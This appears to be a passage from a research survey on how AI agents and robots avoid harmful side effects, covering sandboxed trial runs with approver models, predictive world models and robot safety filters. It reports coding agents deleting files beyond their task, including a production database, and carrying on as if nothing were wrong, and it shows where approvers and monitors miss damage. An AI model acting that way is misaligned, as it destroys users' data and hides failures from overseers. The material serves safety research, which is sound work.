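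An agent should therefore save its questions for actions that nobody can undo, and combine related ones before the work starts, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does. Even then, the person may not know the answer. If neither the robot nor the owner knows whether a new cleaning fluid will strip the varnish from a table, the owner's approval doesn't make the fluid safe. But the owner does know whether a small mark on the underside would matter, and can give the robot permission to test the fluid there.

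## Trying a software action on a copy or in a predictive model

Software actions are often safer to test than physical ones. Testing a cleaning fluid on the underside of a table leaves a small mark, but a computer can copy a whole folder or database. An agent, or the program that supervises it, can run a command on the copy, check what changed and delete the copy. Nobody can copy a kitchen this way, so robots depend more on simulators.

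The alternative is to have a model predict what the command will do. This can cover systems the agent has no way to copy, such as another company's server. But the prediction may be wrong or incomplete, while running the command on a copy shows what it really does, at least to the copy.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to run `make clean && make` to delete old build files and rebuild a program. The project's Makefile determines what `clean` deletes. In one project it deletes only the build folder, which the next command recreates, but in another it deletes the source code and the Git history. An approver who reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

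*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports where its reaction is known, and the harm was permanent in 40% of those where the outcome is known. About a quarter of the reports behind these two figures are demonstrated attacks, not accidents. In one accident, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line replaces an unprotected `~` with that directory's path. Running the command on a copy first would have revealed the missing directory, even if the agent did not know how the command line treats `~`.

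### From snapshot to rollback

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each shell command first and then decides whether to keep the result:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network switched off. It records the files the command touches, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts, and holds back the output from the agent.
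3. It compares the workspace before and after, and condenses the findings into a short report. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines.
4. A separate language model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It decides whether the effects fall within the request.
5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the new state and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

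An allowed command runs only once, so there is no second run that could turn out differently.

In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, a command that also deletes three tables. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Claude Code's built-in approver, Auto Mode, judges commands without seeing their effects, and it allowed the same command.

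The procedure is fairly quick. The snapshot, comparison and clean-up add about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approver typically takes another three seconds.

### Observed effects compared with predicted ones

Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks to test Caper on hidden side effects. In each task, a user makes an ordinary request, such as formatting a project, and names a tool to run. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The tool consists of readable scripts in 78 tasks and is a compiled program in the other 24. Every task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a mistake.

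| What the approver received | Tasks that ended in damage | Tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Conversation only | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 61.8% | 2.9% |

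A language model made the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. Using these predictions prevented damage about as well as running the command did, since the damage rates of 3.9% and 7.8% differ by only four tasks. But the approver, when given predictions, also blocked about half of the harmless scripts and every harmless compiled program, because the predictor couldn't read compiled programs. When given observed effects, it blocked only one of 102 safe twins. Auto Mode, tested with the same agent, blocked few safe twins but let 62.7% of the dangerous tasks end in damage.

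The comparison has to show changes in a form that makes damage visible. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, the number of tasks with a wrongly overwritten file rose from three to ten, because an overwritten file keeps its name. Deletions were no harder to catch without those lines. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a similar system for office documents that compares text line by line, spreadsheets cell by cell and presentations slide by slide.

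The approver still has to recognise that a change is harmful. When a weaker model was the approver, seeing the observed effects cut the share of harmless twins it wrongly blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but damage occurred in 33.3% of tasks, compared with 25.5% when it had only the conversation. Harm is also easier to recognise in this test than in most real work, because the damage always affects a file the request doesn't mention, while many real requests require changes to files the user never names.

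### Leaving the judgement to the agent

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent can inspect what changed and return to an earlier snapshot. In their tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, though the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as agents without it and interrupted the user less.

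Wu and colleagues recreated this set-up for their 102 dangerous tasks. Only three of the 66 runs in which the agent undid something ended in damage, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. The overall damage rate of 35.3% slightly overstates the risk with YoloFS, because it counts damage in the staging area before a user has reviewed it. But the agent overlooked the damage in about a third of the runs despite having a summary of every change, and a busy user could easily do the same.

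Agents do even worse when they have to decide whether to run a test. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine vision-language models try out actions in an exact clone of their environment. One task was Sokoban, a puzzle in which a box pushed into a corner is stuck for good. The models seldom used the clone, and apart from the GPT-5 family, most did worse on average with access to it. They had trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and using it in their next decision. The newest models may be better at this, but a supervising program that tests every command doesn't depend on the agent noticing that a test is needed.

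### What a copy cannot show or undo

A copy protects the original only if nothing connects the two. The "mirror" in the Claude Code incident was a copy meant for safe testing, but its junctions pointed to the live files. Caper's container is meant to prevent this.

The snapshot also has to cover everything the command can change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent with two ways to undo its work. One logs the files the agent changes with its own tools, but it can miss files changed by a script. The other uses Git to save a snapshot of the project at every step that modifies files. A snapshot of the project alone can't restore anything outside it, and 42% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues analysed involved harm outside the project folder.

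Restoring a snapshot doesn't unsend an email or refund a payment. Caper switches off the network for this reason, so a command that sends an email fails in the container. The approver learns which server the command tried to contact, but not what the server or the recipient would have done. Developers can supply a made-up reply so that the command continues, but everything it does afterwards depends on whether the reply was realistic. A copy therefore helps least with the calls that nobody can reverse because they reach the outside world.

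The PocketOS deletion was a call of this kind. The agent sent a request to Railway, so a test on a copy of its own workspace would have shown an attempt to contact Railway but no data loss. The test would have needed a copy of the volume and a record of which environments used it to show the loss of the production database, and only Railway could have supplied both.

A copy can also differ from the original in ways that affect the test. Suppose a clean-up script deletes files that nobody has changed for 30 days. If copying the folder gave every file today's date, the script will delete nothing in the test but may delete thousands of files in the real folder. Wu and colleagues warn that a tool whose effects depend on time, chance or its surroundings may behave differently when it runs again. Some effects also happen only after the test ends. A command that schedules a deletion for midnight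 changes only one line in a schedule during the test, and the approver has to realise what that line will do.

### Predicting instead of running

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of an action, so an agent can test actions before taking them. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that agents should do most of their practice in such models when real actions are slow, expensive or unsafe. For example, an agent working in a person's live account could move real money by mistake.

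ToolEmu, which Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early version of this idea. When the agent calls a tool, a language model writes a plausible result in the tool's place, and the agent continues from there. The purpose is to find risky behaviour without building each tool or putting anything real at risk.

ToolEmu is better suited to finding general weaknesses than to checking a particular call. If the agent deletes a fictional storage volume without checking whether two environments share it, the developers have still found a useful example of a weakness. But before a real deletion, the agent needs to check whether the actual volume is shared. As Wu and colleagues point out, an emulated effect is the language model's prediction of what a call will do, which may differ from what the code does.

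#### Predicting the next screen

Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Using World Model*, trained a two-stage model to predict what Word, Excel and PowerPoint will show after an action. First, a vision-language model describes in words how the proposed action will change the current screen, for instance that a menu will open. An image-editing model then draws the next screen from that description. Most of the screen stays the same after a click, so the description focuses the image model on the small part that changes.

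The training data came from recorded sessions in which agents used the real programs. GPT-5 compared the screens before and after each action and wrote the descriptions that the first stage learned from.

To use the model, an agent proposes several actions, receives a predicted screen for each and picks one. If the task is to protect a workbook with a password, for example, the predictions show which of several buttons leads to the right menu. Guan and colleagues measured how often four agents completed their tasks:

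| Agent | No prediction | Predicted screen | Predicted screen and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.7% | 36.5% |

The predicted screen produced small gains of 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Adding the description made every agent do worse than with the screen alone, perhaps because the two sometimes contradicted each other.

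The model's main limitation for catching side effects is that it predicts only the next screen. If deleting a column in Excel breaks a formula on another sheet, even a perfect prediction may not show the broken formula.

#### Looking ahead with documentation

*R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) retrieves tutorials relevant to the task and gives them to a language model, which uses them to predict several steps ahead. The agent proposes possible actions, and the model describes what would follow from each and ranks the predicted outcomes against one another. Ranking helps when several outcomes look plausible and would receive the same score if judged separately.

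They tested the system on 87 tasks from OSWorld, which covers desktop programs, and 113 from WebArena, which covers websites. They chose tasks for which tutorials existed. The success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were:

| Method | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Neither tutorials nor look-ahead | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Tutorials only | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| Look-ahead only | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| Look-ahead with tutorials | 38.5% | 34.6% |

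Looking more than two steps ahead made the agents less successful without tutorials, but with tutorials they kept improving up to three steps. For tasks without ready-made tutorials, Mei and colleagues had a model write some from recordings of agents doing other tasks. This raised the success rate of the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 45.8% to 49.3%.

These are again measures of task success. Tutorials mostly explain how to do a task, and they help predict side effects only if their writers mentioned those effects.

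### Predicting which components a change will break

In *Software World Models*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) come closest to predicting side effects directly, by training a model to predict which components a code change will break. A coding agent usually works on one part of a larger system and runs that part's tests. Its change may pass them all and still break a billing service that another team maintains.

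The standard approach is to graph which components depend on which and mark everything connected to the changed part. This wrongly marks some components that tolerate the change, and it misses others that depend on the changed part through a link absent from the graph. Su and colleagues call such a link a hidden channel. In their artificial systems, hidden channels accounted for about 35% of the broken components.

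To collect training data, the researchers restored a system to a saved state, made a change, ran the checks on the other components and recorded what broke. They then restored the same state and tried a different change. Because the starting state was the same, any difference in the damage came from the changes. They then trained a language model to predict the recorded damage.

By sampling many predictions for the same change, an agent can estimate the probability that each component will break. It should update a component in advance if

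$$\beta > \frac{c_{\text{update}}}{c_{\text{damage}}}$$

where $\beta$ is that probability and the two costs are those of updating the component and of leaving it broken. If an update costs 0.05 and a broken component costs 0.25, the threshold is 0.2. If 16 of 64 predictions say the billing service will break, $\beta$ is 0.25 and the agent should update it.

Su and colleagues scored the predictions with F1, which combines the share of predicted breaks that were real with the share of real breaks that the model predicted, and has a maximum of 1. On artificial systems absent from training, the model scored 0.571 and the dependency graph 0.431. The scores were 0.304 and 0.189 for hidden channels, and 0.198 and 0.137 for real software libraries. The model finds some damage that the graph misses, but still misses a lot. The graph was better for the dependencies it contained, so it makes sense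 to use both.

The training also changed what a small coding agent did. On the artificial systems, the agent listed 59% of the components that would break, up from 44%, and left an average of 0.36 broken per task, down from 0.60. On real libraries, it listed 50%, up from 28%, and left an average of 0.31 broken per task, down from 0.39.

Running the checks can still work better than relying on predictions. In a separate comparison, plans based on the model's probabilities scored an average of 0.757, while checking every component scored 0.826 when the cost of checks was low and 0.780 when it was doubled. The predictions were useful for deciding when to do a trial run of the whole system. Using them this way scored 0.823, the same as doing a trial run every time, at a fifth of the cost.

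### How prediction errors build up

*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models can predict how a change will affect a running service. Each of the 255 scenarios gives the model a service's code, a history of calls and responses, and one small change to the code or the stored data. The model must predict the responses to 40 future calls, and Zhang checks the predictions by running the service.

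One service limits how many requests a customer can make. The change causes it to reject any request of size 1. A later request of size 1, which the service would have accepted without the change, now fails. The next request, of size 3, still succeeds, but the customer's total is now 3 instead of 4. The model can predict this total only if it accounts for the earlier rejection.

The change doesn't affect most future calls, so a program that ignores it predicts 75.7% of all responses correctly, more than any of the four models did. Zhang therefore concentrated on effect steps, the calls whose responses the change alters, where the program gets none right.

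| Model | With the true earlier responses | With no earlier future responses | With its own earlier predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 61.2% | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.7% | 29.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.3% | 23.2% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.4% | 25.1% | 27.3% |

The first column applies to an agent that acts one step at a time, since it receives the real response to each call before predicting the next. The last column applies to an agent that checks a whole plan before starting. In that case, the first wrong prediction typically came at the second or third call. Only DeepSeek ever got all 40 calls right, in 1.2% of scenarios.

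A simple calculation shows why long predictions fail. If a model predicts each effect correctly with probability 0.58, roughly the average in the first column, and its errors are independent, the chance of predicting three effects in a row is

$$0.58^3 \approx 0.20$$

Real errors aren't independent, because one wrong prediction can cause later ones, and a model that understands a scenario well may get the whole sequence right. In the test with its own predictions, DeepSeek got the first call right in 73.7% of scenarios, counting unaffected calls as well. If errors were independent at that rate, it would have got the first ten calls right in about 5% of scenarios. The actual figure was 9.8%, which is still low.

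Zhang had switched off step-by-step reasoning for three of the models. Turning it on for DeepSeek raised its score on effect steps from 62.3% to 81.1% when it was given the true earlier responses, and from 24.6% to 34.5% when it was not. Stronger models would probably do better too. In a companion test where the changes did not affect the future calls, DeepSeek and Kimi wrongly predicted a different response more than a fifth of the time, so a warning based on such predictions would also raise many false alarms.

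### When the agent and the predictor share a blind spot

An agent and a predictor trained on the same data tend to have the same gaps in their knowledge, as do the models in an ensemble. Railway, for example, stores a volume's backups on the volume itself. If the agent lacks this information, a second copy of the same model will probably predict that the backups survive when the volume is deleted. Because this prediction matches the agent's own expectation, it will look like confirmation.

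Suppose an agent would miss 20 of 100 side effects, and so would its predictor. If their errors were independent, they would have only about four misses in common, but if they were the same model with the same information, they might have nearly all 20 in common. Researchers could measure the overlap by having both predict the side effects of a set of tool calls, running the calls on copies and counting the effects that neither predicted.

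A predictive model with the same knowledge gaps as the agent can still help when the agent has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, just as asking the agent directly can. When the agent lacks that knowledge, the model needs information that the agent doesn't have.

Documentation is one source of missing information. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, the same model served as both agent and predictor. Three models wrote plans, 50–65% of which matched the documented procedure without tutorials and 85–95% with them. The sample was small, but the models hadn't changed, so the tutorials must have supplied something they lacked. Like a label, though, documentation usually describes a tool in general, so it rarely corrects a false premise.

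A predictive model can also learn from records of what happened. Guan and colleagues trained theirs on real screens, but GPT-5 described those screens for the first stage of training, so any change it overlooked would be missing from that stage. Su and colleagues trained theirs on executed changes and deliberately looked for cases in which the dependency graph had been wrong. On real libraries, this search exposed a hidden channel in 24.4% of the changes that passed local tests, compared with 15.7% when they chose changes at random. Such a model can predict effects that are absent from general language models' training data, but only for systems similar to the ones its developers ran.

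Actually running an action on a copy can show an effect that nobody knew about beforehand. The approver may still share the agent's blind spot about whether a change matters, but it no longer has to predict the change. Even a model that knew nothing about Railway's backups could tell from a comparison that they were gone, if someone had given it a copy of the volume to delete.

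## Predicting physical outcomes with a robot's learned world model

A robot can't undo what it does to a kitchen by restoring a snapshot, so it has to predict what a movement will do before making it. With an ordinary physics simulator, somebody has to describe the shape, weight and stiffness of every object, which is hard for liquids or an open bag. A learned world model is trained to make these predictions from recordings of a robot at work. Several groups have used such models to stop robots from spilling, knocking over and dropping things.

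### From camera images to an internal state

A robot's world model has two main parts. An encoder turns the current camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state $z$. A dynamics model takes that state and a proposed action $a$ and predicts the next state, $f(z, a)$. The robot can predict many steps ahead without moving by feeding each predicted state back into the dynamics model with another action. After it moves, the encoder uses new camera images to correct the state.

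*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a block-pulling task in which an encoder compresses two images, with 98,304 colour values in total, into 1,536 numbers. Engineers usually train such encoders to help reconstruct images or predict the next state. Neither goal ensures that the numbers keep a small detail that matters only for safety.

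### Finding the point of no return

A latent safety filter uses the world model's predictions to check each action before the robot takes it. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tests one on a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles.

People first label recorded images as failures or not, according to whether any sweets have fallen out. A small network learns from these labels to give each latent state a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure. This score alone comes too late, because it turns negative only when the sweets are already on the table. The filter therefore also learns a value that looks ahead:

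$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(f(z, a))\big\}$$

The maximum means that the robot takes the best available actions from now on, and the minimum selects the worst moment along the way. If $V$ is negative, the robot has failed or can no longer avoid failing.

Suppose somebody has yanked the closed end of the bag upwards. Nothing has fallen yet, so $\ell$ is 0.8, but the robot's three possible actions lead to states with values of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.2. The best of these is −0.2, so $V$ = min(0.8, −0.2) = −0.2, and a spill is unavoidable. One step earlier, $\ell$ was 0.9 and the robot's best action, lowering the bag, would have led to a state with a value of 0.5. $V$ was therefore min(0.9, 0.5) = 0.5, and the robot could still have prevented the spill.

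The filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If that state's value is above a small margin (0.3 in the Skittles experiment), the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest value. The filter works the same way whether the proposed action came from a person with a remote control or from a trained robot policy.

Nakamura and colleagues learn $V$ by trial and error inside the world model, so this stage causes no further spills. In a simulation where an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, they replayed a run that ended with the red blocks lying flat. $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and the failure score turned negative at step 28.

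### The open bag of Skittles

The world model for the real arm learned from 1,300 recordings. The robot moved at random in 1,000 of them, and a person lifted the bag in the other 300, spilling in half of those.

To get a robot that spills reliably, Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had secretly sealed the opening, so nothing fell out and the policy couldn't learn what this movement does to an open bag. The policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs (73%) without the filter, often losing most of the Skittles, and in 4 of 15 (26%) with it, three times dropping only one Skittle. A second policy, trained on careful demonstrations, dropped only one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter apparently didn't interfere with it.

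Nakamura and colleagues then replayed one recorded spill with items absent from the filter's training data. The filter still prevented the spill with green and purple Skittles bags and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with Classic and Peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and more papery. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but couldn't stop it. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags while the dynamics model still predicted the motion of a Skittles bag. A new colour did no harm because it doesn't change how a bag moves. These were only a few replays, but they separate changes in appearance from changes in how an object moves, which are easy to confuse in camera images.

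Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some failures. The filter also protects only against outcomes that somebody has labelled as failures, so it would let the robot dirty a rug if nobody had labelled dirty rugs that way.

### A safe prediction for an action never seen

A gap in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on data with no right turns, the filter was too cautious because it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle.

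Predicting that a harmful action is safe is a more dangerous error than the reverse. Seo and colleagues trained a car's world model on recordings that never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they had the model predict what would happen if the car drove into that area, the predicted car jumped to somewhere safe, because the model had only ever produced states like those in its training data. A value function learned from such predictions will rate driving into the area as harmless.

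The most obvious check, whether the predicted state looks familiar, also fails because the model has replaced an unknown outcome with a familiar one. The check has to consider the current state together with the action.

### Treating ignorance as a failure

UNISafe, the filter that Seo and colleagues built, treats high epistemic uncertainty as another kind of failure to avoid. Five small networks (ten for the car) each predict the next latent state from the current state and the action, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty $u$, after subtracting the part due to chance. Training several complete world models would have been slower and, in their tests, less reliable. The failure score becomes

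$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the most uncertainty the filter accepts and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. If $\epsilon$ is 1, $\kappa$ is 1 and $u$ is 1.4, the second term is −0.4, so the filter counts the state as a failure however safe it looks. Because $V$ looks ahead, the robot also turns back before it reaches a point from which every action leads somewhere unknown.

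Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out recordings. For each of the block task's 100 recordings, they found the level that 95% of its steps stayed below, then set $\epsilon$ to the 96th smallest of these levels. Like other conformal thresholds, $\epsilon$ limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't limit how often dangers are missed.

In one test with the simulated car, the training data contained 1,000 safe runs and no failures, so the filter had to infer the forbidden area from uncertainty alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe states and on unsafe states, was 0.94. A detector that checked only whether the predicted state was familiar scored 0.77.

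In the harder block task, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top one on the stack. The plain filter in the table works like the one for the Skittles.

| Blocks | Filter | Done without failure | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| | Plain | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| | UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Varied size, weight and friction | None | 48% | 52% | 0% |
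| | Plain | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| | UNISafe | 64% | 22% | 14% |

When the blocks varied, the plain filter hardly reduced failures, while UNISafe more than halved them. But UNISafe replaced the robot's action in about 38% of steps on the standard blocks, compared with 7% for the plain filter, and it left more tasks unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also used a real robot arm to play Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower without knocking it over. They trained the world model on 720 recordings, 90 of them failures, then replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82% of replays with the plain filter and 8% with UNISafe. The training data lacked most of the ways a Jenga tower can fall, so this is good evidence that a filter can use the model's uncertainty to prevent failures missing from its training data.

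If even UNISafe's safest action has an uncertainty above $\epsilon$, the robot stops and asks for human help. In the Jenga set-up, drastically changing the scene triggered a stop, but changing the colour of the target block didn't.

### Uncertainty that fades while the error grows

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing when a prediction is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested this in the type of world model that UNISafe uses, on four simulated control tasks such as making a two-legged figure run. They trained the model five times for each task and had it predict 50 steps ahead from both familiar and unfamiliar states. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

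When predictions started from an unfamiliar state, the uncertainty was appropriately high at first. Within a few steps it fell to the level seen from a familiar start, even though the error kept growing. The predictions seemed to drift back towards states that were common in training, where the networks agree. In a model that used body positions instead of images, the predictions became unstable and the uncertainty stayed high. The image-based models also overestimated future rewards, apparently because the figure was doing well in most of the familiar states.

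Berger and colleagues caution that their evidence for the drift is qualitative. The mismatch between uncertainty and error is better established, and it means that low uncertainty at the end of a long prediction is weak evidence that the prediction is right.

A safety filter is partly protected against this because its value is set by the worst moment of a predicted sequence. One early spike in uncertainty above the threshold marks the whole sequence as a failure, even if the uncertainty then fades. The filter can still miss the problem when the first step into unfamiliar territory looks only slightly unusual.

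### Adjusting to predictions that turned out wrong

The networks can also make the same wrong prediction from the beginning. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated car that enters a slippery zone, where it travels 1.5 times as fast as in training. The uncertainty score was the same inside the zone as outside it, and a car using UNISafe hit an obstacle. All the networks had learned from the same 1,500 runs on normal ground, and nothing in their inputs would have made their predictions differ.

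Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. After each step, their filter compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the new image. It then uses the lowest value of $V$ that it finds in a region around the next prediction. The region's radius grows with recent errors, so the filter interferes little while the model is accurate and intervenes sooner after a large error.

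The rule adjusts the radius toward a chosen rate of misses, which are steps where the true error exceeds the radius. With a target of 20% and the paper's step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the setting that controls the radius by 0.04, which tends to widen the region, and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. These changes balance when one step in five is a miss. An upper limit on the radius keeps the filter from accounting for states that make no physical sense.

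In the slippery zone, the error rose as soon as the car sped up, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also compared four filters in 480 replayed runs on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures, while the other two prevented few. When the filters received images that were ten frames (about two thirds of a second) old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

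The model had learned what tilting a dustpan does, but the old images gave it the wrong position for the dustpan. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed low, as one would expect, because it measures gaps in what the model has learned.

The mathematical guarantee is loose. It limits how often the error exceeds the radius and doesn't cover how often the robot fails. With the real arm's settings and a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, it allows the error to exceed the radius in up to about 56% of steps, and that limit holds with a probability of only 75%.

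A more basic limit is that the filter can react only after a prediction has been wrong. The car had several steps between the first prediction error and the obstacle, but if a robot grips a thin glass too hard, the first error may come when the glass breaks. Cao and Bansal reduce this risk somewhat by starting each run with the largest permitted radius and shrinking it as evidence arrives, but they describe their method as reactive. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead prepares the filter in advance by training it against deliberately disturbed predictions.

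### Testing a robot in generated video

A world model can also reveal unsafe behavior before anyone deploys the robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings. Given a starting image and the robot's planned movements, the fine-tuned model generates eight seconds of video from four camera views. The robot's policy uses these images in place of real camera footage to choose its next movements. An image editor can add a new object to the starting scene, so researchers can test the policy with that object without buying or breaking a real one.

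The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials, in which eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy attempted five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions well but underestimated their success rates. The team also tested the best version with a different background, soft toys added as distractions or a new object to pick up. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across these changes, and the simulator correctly predicted that a new object would be the hardest for the robot to handle. It was less useful for comparing versions on new objects, because every version did badly. The videos showed why, as when the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl and went for a familiar banana instead.

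For safety tests, the team generated scenes in which the danger depends on how the robot moves. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. It also followed an instruction to close a laptop while a pair of scissors was lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team rebuilt these scenes with props. However, these are selected examples, and the team does not report how often predicted dangers proved real or how often the simulator missed real ones.

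The simulator also has trouble modeling contact, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper handles something else. The laptop test worked even though the simulator didn't predict what scissors do to a screen, because a person watching the video could work that out. The method is therefore much better at showing what a robot will do than at discovering effects nobody knows about.

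### What the compressed state leaves out

Even with perfect dynamics, a world model can't predict harm to an object if its encoder has discarded the information about that object. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured this in a simulated maze where a robot pushes a ball towards a goal and a block is placed at random in each run. The block appears in the camera images but not in the sensor readings of the ball's position and speed.

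If two scenes have the same latent state, a filter must treat them alike, even if an action is safe in one and causes a collision in the other. Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded actions into cells with similar latent states and similar movements. Suppose a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell can block the dangerous action only by blocking the nine safe ones too. The share of safe actions that fall in such mixed cells, which they call the overlap, is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can block while still blocking every recorded dangerous action.

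Mootz and colleagues compared three sources for the latent state. They calibrated each working filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. These filters could make finer distinctions than one decision per cell.

| Latent state | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the robot's ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
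| From a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| From a separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The ordinary world model kept almost no information about the block. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, its filter never distinguished the safe scene from the dangerous one. The filter still met its overall 2% target because most dangers came from the walls, but it let through a much larger share of the dangers from the block.

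Without any filter, the robot also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all runs ended in a collision with a wall and 11% in a collision with the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%. This is the best of the three results, but it comes from a single maze, and the encoder learned from labels that included collisions with the block. An encoder trained only on dangers people have labelled may not keep the features of a danger they haven't thought of.

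### The price of caution

Stricter filters reject more safe actions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the accepted share of dangerous actions from 2% to 0.2%, the share of safe actions rejected rose from 16% to 28% for the filter with the separate encoder, and from 30% to 67% for the filter on the ordinary world model.

The kind of uncertainty that a filter penalises also affects how often the robot leaves its task unfinished. Seo and colleagues tried a version of UNISafe that didn't separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. In the block task, it failed slightly less often than the standard version (18% of runs instead of 20%), but it left 28% unfinished instead of 8%. Cao and Bansal tested standard UNISafe in a simulation where an arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they disturbed the timing of the model or its images, UNISafe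 had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it classified so many states as unknown that the arm often didn't finish. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also warns that overrides by these filters can cause abrupt changes in the robot's movements.

Cao and Bansal point out that an unfinished task is usually much less harmful than a broken vase. A high refusal rate can therefore be acceptable around fragile objects, but it makes less sense in a home where nearly every object is new to the robot and few are dangerous. A filter that treats the unknown as a failure can't distinguish a new cushion from a new vase if its networks' predictions disagree about both.

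More data reduces the need for this caution. Seo and colleagues used 1,000 careful runs of the simulated car and varied the number of random runs, some of which crashed. With no random runs, the plain filter did no better than guessing, at a balanced accuracy of 0.50, while UNISafe reached 0.84. With 50 random runs, the plain filter scored 0.84 and UNISafe 0.93, and with 500, both reached 0.97. Simulated crashes do no damage, but a robot that needs such data about a real vase has to get it without breaking the vase.

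## Small experiments on unfamiliar objects and tools

When nobody knows what an action will do and the agent has no copy or simulator to test it on, the agent can try something small and reversible and watch what happens. For example, it can put a drop of cleaning fluid on the underside of a table.

### Moving one file first

Suppose an agent on a Windows computer has to move 500 photos to a folder called `archive`. It first creates a one-line text file called `probe.txt` and moves only that file. Then it lists the files.

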